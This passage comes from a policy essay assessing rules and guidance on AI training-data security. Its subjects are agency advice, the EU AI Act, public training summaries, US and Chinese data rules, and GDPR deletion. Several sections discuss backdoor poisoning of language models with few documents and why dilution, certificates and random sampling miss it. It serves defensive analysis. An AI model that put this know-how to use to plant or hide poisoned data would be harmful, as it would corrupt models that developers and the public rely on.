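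Most of these practices come from ordinary computer security. The Atlantic Council's *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (2025) urges policymakers to identify which parts of the data supply chain they can make more secure and which risks need new measures. Poisoned web text is one risk that needs new measures.

The advice on access control has the strongest support from incidents, since stolen passwords, keys and tokens caused most of the recent thefts. Yet the guidance covers access control in one short paragraph and doesn't discuss leaked keys or prompt injection.

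That paragraph advises organisations to generally classify an AI system's output at the same level as its input, which would be hard to put into practice. Like Bell and LaPadula's rules, this would stop the city's traffic system from answering the public if it had learned from any secret data.

The agencies consider it impractical to prescribe exact methods for filtering text at the scale of the web, and they call such filtering "a best-effort endeavor". They advise organisations that can't check web-crawled data properly not to use it for now. But a company that follows this advice and licenses a language model instead still depends on the developer's filters.

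Another proposal is to trust only material that appears on many websites, such as a picture with the same caption on all of them. This would stop an attacker who controls one expired domain. It would work less well against the Pravda network, which runs about 150 sites, and it would discard facts that only one or two pages report.

### Outnumbering the poison

The guidance recommends countering false information in training data by adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned samples so that the model "forgets" them. It limits this advice to cases with few poisoned samples. But Souly and colleagues found five months later that even 250 poisoned documents can be enough to compromise a model.

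Diluting poisoned data with clean data should help when the clean data contradict the poison. If ten planted pages give the wrong opening date for a bridge, a thousand correct pages will probably outweigh them. Dilution also weakened the general preferences in *Phantom Transfer*, but it does little against a backdoor, because clean text never contains the trigger.

The guidance suggests creating new samples by slightly altering existing ones, which could help the attacker. A developer who hasn't found the poisoned documents would alter and copy them along with everything else. If the dataset ended up with ten versions of each document, 25 poisoned documents would become 250. If the altered copies kept the trigger and worked as well as new poisoned documents, an attack that was too small to succeed might succeed. Adding clean data from a separate, trusted source avoids this problem.

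### Certificates of clean data

The agencies also advise organisations to consider requiring a formal certificate from each supplier of datasets or models, in which the supplier attests that its systems are free from known compromised data.

The customer could hardly check this, because suppliers usually deliver a model without its training data. An auditor with access to the data could search for poison that somebody had already identified, but there seems to be no widely used public list of poisoned documents like those for software flaws. The word "known" also discourages suppliers from looking for poison, since a supplier that never looks can sign truthfully.

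Regulators have more power than customers. Gao (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that the European Commission's AI Office can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models. An evaluation could still easily miss a backdoor. Companies that build on a general-purpose model can complain to the office if the developer's documentation or cybersecurity falls short.

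A certificate would still give a customer someone to hold responsible, and it would be easier to check if it covered the supplier's methods instead of the purity of the data. The guidance partly takes this approach by saying that developers should ideally describe their filters and provide test results. An auditor could add 100 documents that imitate known attacks to a test copy of the incoming data and count how many the filter removed. If the filter removed 90, an attacker who needed 250 documents in the training data would have to plant about 2,500.

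### Later guidance

The May 2025 document doesn't seem to have a revised edition, but some of the same agencies worked on later guidance about the wider AI supply chain. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) first published it in October, and agencies from seven other countries, including the NSA, joined an expanded version in March 2026. The additions listed in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) include quarantining outside data and testing them before use.

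The newer guidance doesn't list outnumbering poisoned data with clean data as a protective measure. It also warns that a hash can't reveal changes made before the data was published. Both the omission and the warning fit the research better than the 2025 advice does. Automated tests on quarantined data should catch crude poison, but probably not the harmless-looking kind in *Phantom Transfer*.

The guidance also claims that attackers are already poisoning AI training data and that "joint reporting on AI data security" has confirmed this. That reporting is probably the May 2025 document, which explains how such attacks work and what they might cost but doesn't describe an actual case.

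In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) listed what a software bill of materials for AI, an inventory of a system's parts, should contain. For each dataset, it would give a hash, the sources, the collection and labelling methods, and how sensitive the data are. A company that learned of a breach at a supplier such as Mercor could use these inventories to find models trained on that supplier's data.

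The list is voluntary, and the working group accepts that an inventory can't secure the supply chain without security tools that use it. The group's example for the dataset hash is a single hash of the whole file, which is less useful to an investigator than a hash tree.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places its most detailed data duties on the developers of "high-risk" systems, which include AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), safety components include those whose failure endangers people, so AI that controls traffic lights would probably qualify, but software that only answers drivers' questions probably wouldn't.

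Developers of high-risk systems must have suitable practices for collecting, labelling and cleaning data, and these must cover the data's origin. The datasets must be representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Where appropriate, developers must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. If a system keeps learning after release, they must reduce the risk that its own biased outputs will distort what it learns next.

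Research supports the duty to document origins and labelling, since such records could help the city find a dishonest contractor. The quality standard is much less useful against poisoning, because a dataset with 250 poisoned documents among millions could still be representative and almost free of errors. The Act doesn't specify which measures against poisoning are appropriate, which is understandable, as few have worked reliably in tests.

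These duties, including the Act's explicit duty to guard against data poisoning, don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems had been due to start six days later. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

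Enforcement will depend largely on national authorities, many of which were not ready. Each EU country had to give the Commission a single point of contact by 2 August 2025, but only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026, according to Gao.

### Public summaries of training data

The EU already requires developers of general-purpose models, such as the language models that other companies build into products, to publish a summary of their training content. This requirement took effect for new models on 2 August 2025, and the AI Office could enforce it a year later. Developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). California's AB 2013 also requires public summaries of the data used to train generative AI (*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, 2026).

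The form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) is meant mainly to help people enforce rights such as copyright, so it is a weak security tool. Developers have to name only the web domains that supplied the most text. According to Pinsent Masons, small companies have to name only the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. An obscure site hosting a poisoned page would probably not be listed.

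Pinsent Masons also notes that developers can describe many private datasets in general terms if their use isn't publicly known. Customers therefore couldn't rely on the summaries to show whether a model used data from a breached supplier. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*, the AI Office will check that developers have filled in the form correctly, but not whether a model trained on particular content.

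Compliance was poor until enforcement approached. Blankvoort and colleagues found only five summaries by 12 January 2026. In March, the Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 summaries by 7 August, days after enforcement began, with another 20 apparently missing.

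The lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80 summaries, and 46 models apparently lack one. Google developed 14 of those 46. The lab calls this part of its analysis preliminary, and some of the missing summaries may exist but be hard to find. Of the 64 summaries the lab has graded, only 15 scored a B or better for transparency. The highest grades went mostly to smaller developers, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

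The threat of fines probably explains much of the improvement. The Commission can now restrict a model's sale or fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). But its capacity is limited, and the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

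### Connected devices, foreign transfers and China

The EU's Data Act lets users of connected devices obtain the data their devices generate and have it sent to another company. For example, a driver could ask a carmaker to send trip records to the city's traffic system. These records would be harder to fake than a report typed into an app, because they come from the carmaker.

The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to protect the data on their devices from unauthorised changes and to fix security flaws. It would cover new street cameras and road sensors, but it excludes most cars, which have separate safety and security rules. Neither these protections nor signatures would have stopped Weckert from faking a traffic jam with a handcart of phones.

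The US rule on bulk sensitive data protects confidentiality by banning or restricting deals that would give certain countries, including China and Russia, access to large amounts of Americans' personal data. It covers precise location data from more than 1,000 devices, even if the data is encrypted or has had names removed. Research supports this strictness. In a study by de Montjoye and colleagues, a few location records without names were enough to single out most of the people studied.

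The rule also covers memorisation. In one of its examples, a company licenses a chatbot that can reproduce the sensitive records it trained on. If the company should have known this, the licence can count as a prohibited transfer. The rule controls data leaving the country, so it does little to stop poisoned data from coming in.

China regulates training data directly. Its interim measures on generative AI require developers to use lawful sources and to improve the accuracy and diversity of their data. Under a 2024 technical standard, reviewers examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must be acceptable. A national standard on the same subject followed in November 2025.

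The 2024 test can measure how common illegal or harmful content is, but it is nearly useless for detecting a backdoor planted with few documents. The training text for Souly and colleagues' largest model was equivalent to about 155 million documents of the length used in their study. A random sample of 4,000 would have had only about a 0.6% chance of including any of the 250 poisoned documents. Even if the sample included one, the dataset could still pass, because the test allows up to 160 unacceptable items in the sample.

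The table gives the main dates as of December 2026.

| Rule | Main duty concerning data | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Publish a summary of training content | 2 August 2025 for new models; 2 August 2027 for older ones |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Manage data quality and guard against poisoning | 2 December 2027 if stand-alone; 2 August 2028 in regulated products |
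| Data Act | Give users access to their devices' data | 12 September 2025 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Protect devices and their data | 11 September 2026 for reporting exploited flaws; 11 December 2027 for most duties |
| US bulk data rule | Keep sensitive data from certain countries | 8 April 2025; some compliance duties from 6 October 2025 |
| China's generative AI measures | Use lawful and accurate training data | 15 August 2023 |

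Some of the European rules may change again. In August 2026, EU lawmakers were still negotiating changes to the Data Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### Deletion and permanent records

The NSA and its partners recommend an append-only database, in which nothing is deleted, but the GDPR often gives people the right to have their personal data deleted. On deletion, their guidance mentions only that organisations may need to delete material that is no longer relevant, and doesn't explain how to do so in an append-only database.

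The usual solution is to keep personal data in an ordinary database and put only hashes of the records in the permanent log. A plain hash doesn't protect something as short as a phone number, because a computer could hash all billion combinations of nine unknown digits within minutes and find the match. The city should add a long random number to each record before hashing it. When a driver asks for deletion, the city erases the record and its random number, so nobody can work out the record from its hash. The hash still lets the city check that the other records haven't changed. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, discussed similar techniques for blockchains in draft guidelines in 2025.

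Deletion can also destroy evidence. Someone who had filed false traffic reports could ask the city to erase them before it noticed the attack. The GDPR lets organisations keep data that they need for legal claims, but the city would have to suspect the reports before it could use this exception. Deleting the reports also would not undo what a model had already learned from them.

The AI Act's record-keeping duties only partly help investigators. Developers of high-risk systems must keep technical documents for ten years and automatic logs for at least six months, unless another law, such as privacy law, provides otherwise. The ten-year rule covers documents about the data, not the data themselves, so an investigator might learn which contractor labelled the street footage but have no labels left to check.

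### Sharing, fairness and minimisation

The GDPR also requires data minimisation, which means using only the personal data necessary for a given purpose. This can conflict with the Data Act. For example, one member of a family may ask for a car's data to be shared when the records also reveal where the others have been. The Data Act gives priority to the GDPR in such conflicts. The company needs a separate legal basis for sharing personal data about anyone other than the person asking.

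Testing whether an AI system treats people fairly can also conflict with protecting their personal data. To compare a system's errors across ethnic groups, for example, developers may need to know people's ethnicity, which the GDPR treats as especially sensitive. The original AI Act allowed developers of high-risk systems to use such data if no other data would do, provided that they strictly controlled access and deleted the data afterwards. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Omnibus extended this permission, and IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* notes that the use must still be strictly necessary. The permission helps developers test for unfair treatment, but each new collection of sensitive records gives thieves another target.

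The Data Act's preamble suggests reducing the conflict over data sharing by running the algorithm where the data is stored, so that companies can learn from records without copying them. Federated learning is one way to do this, but a city that used it to learn from drivers' trips could no longer check those trips for poisoned data.
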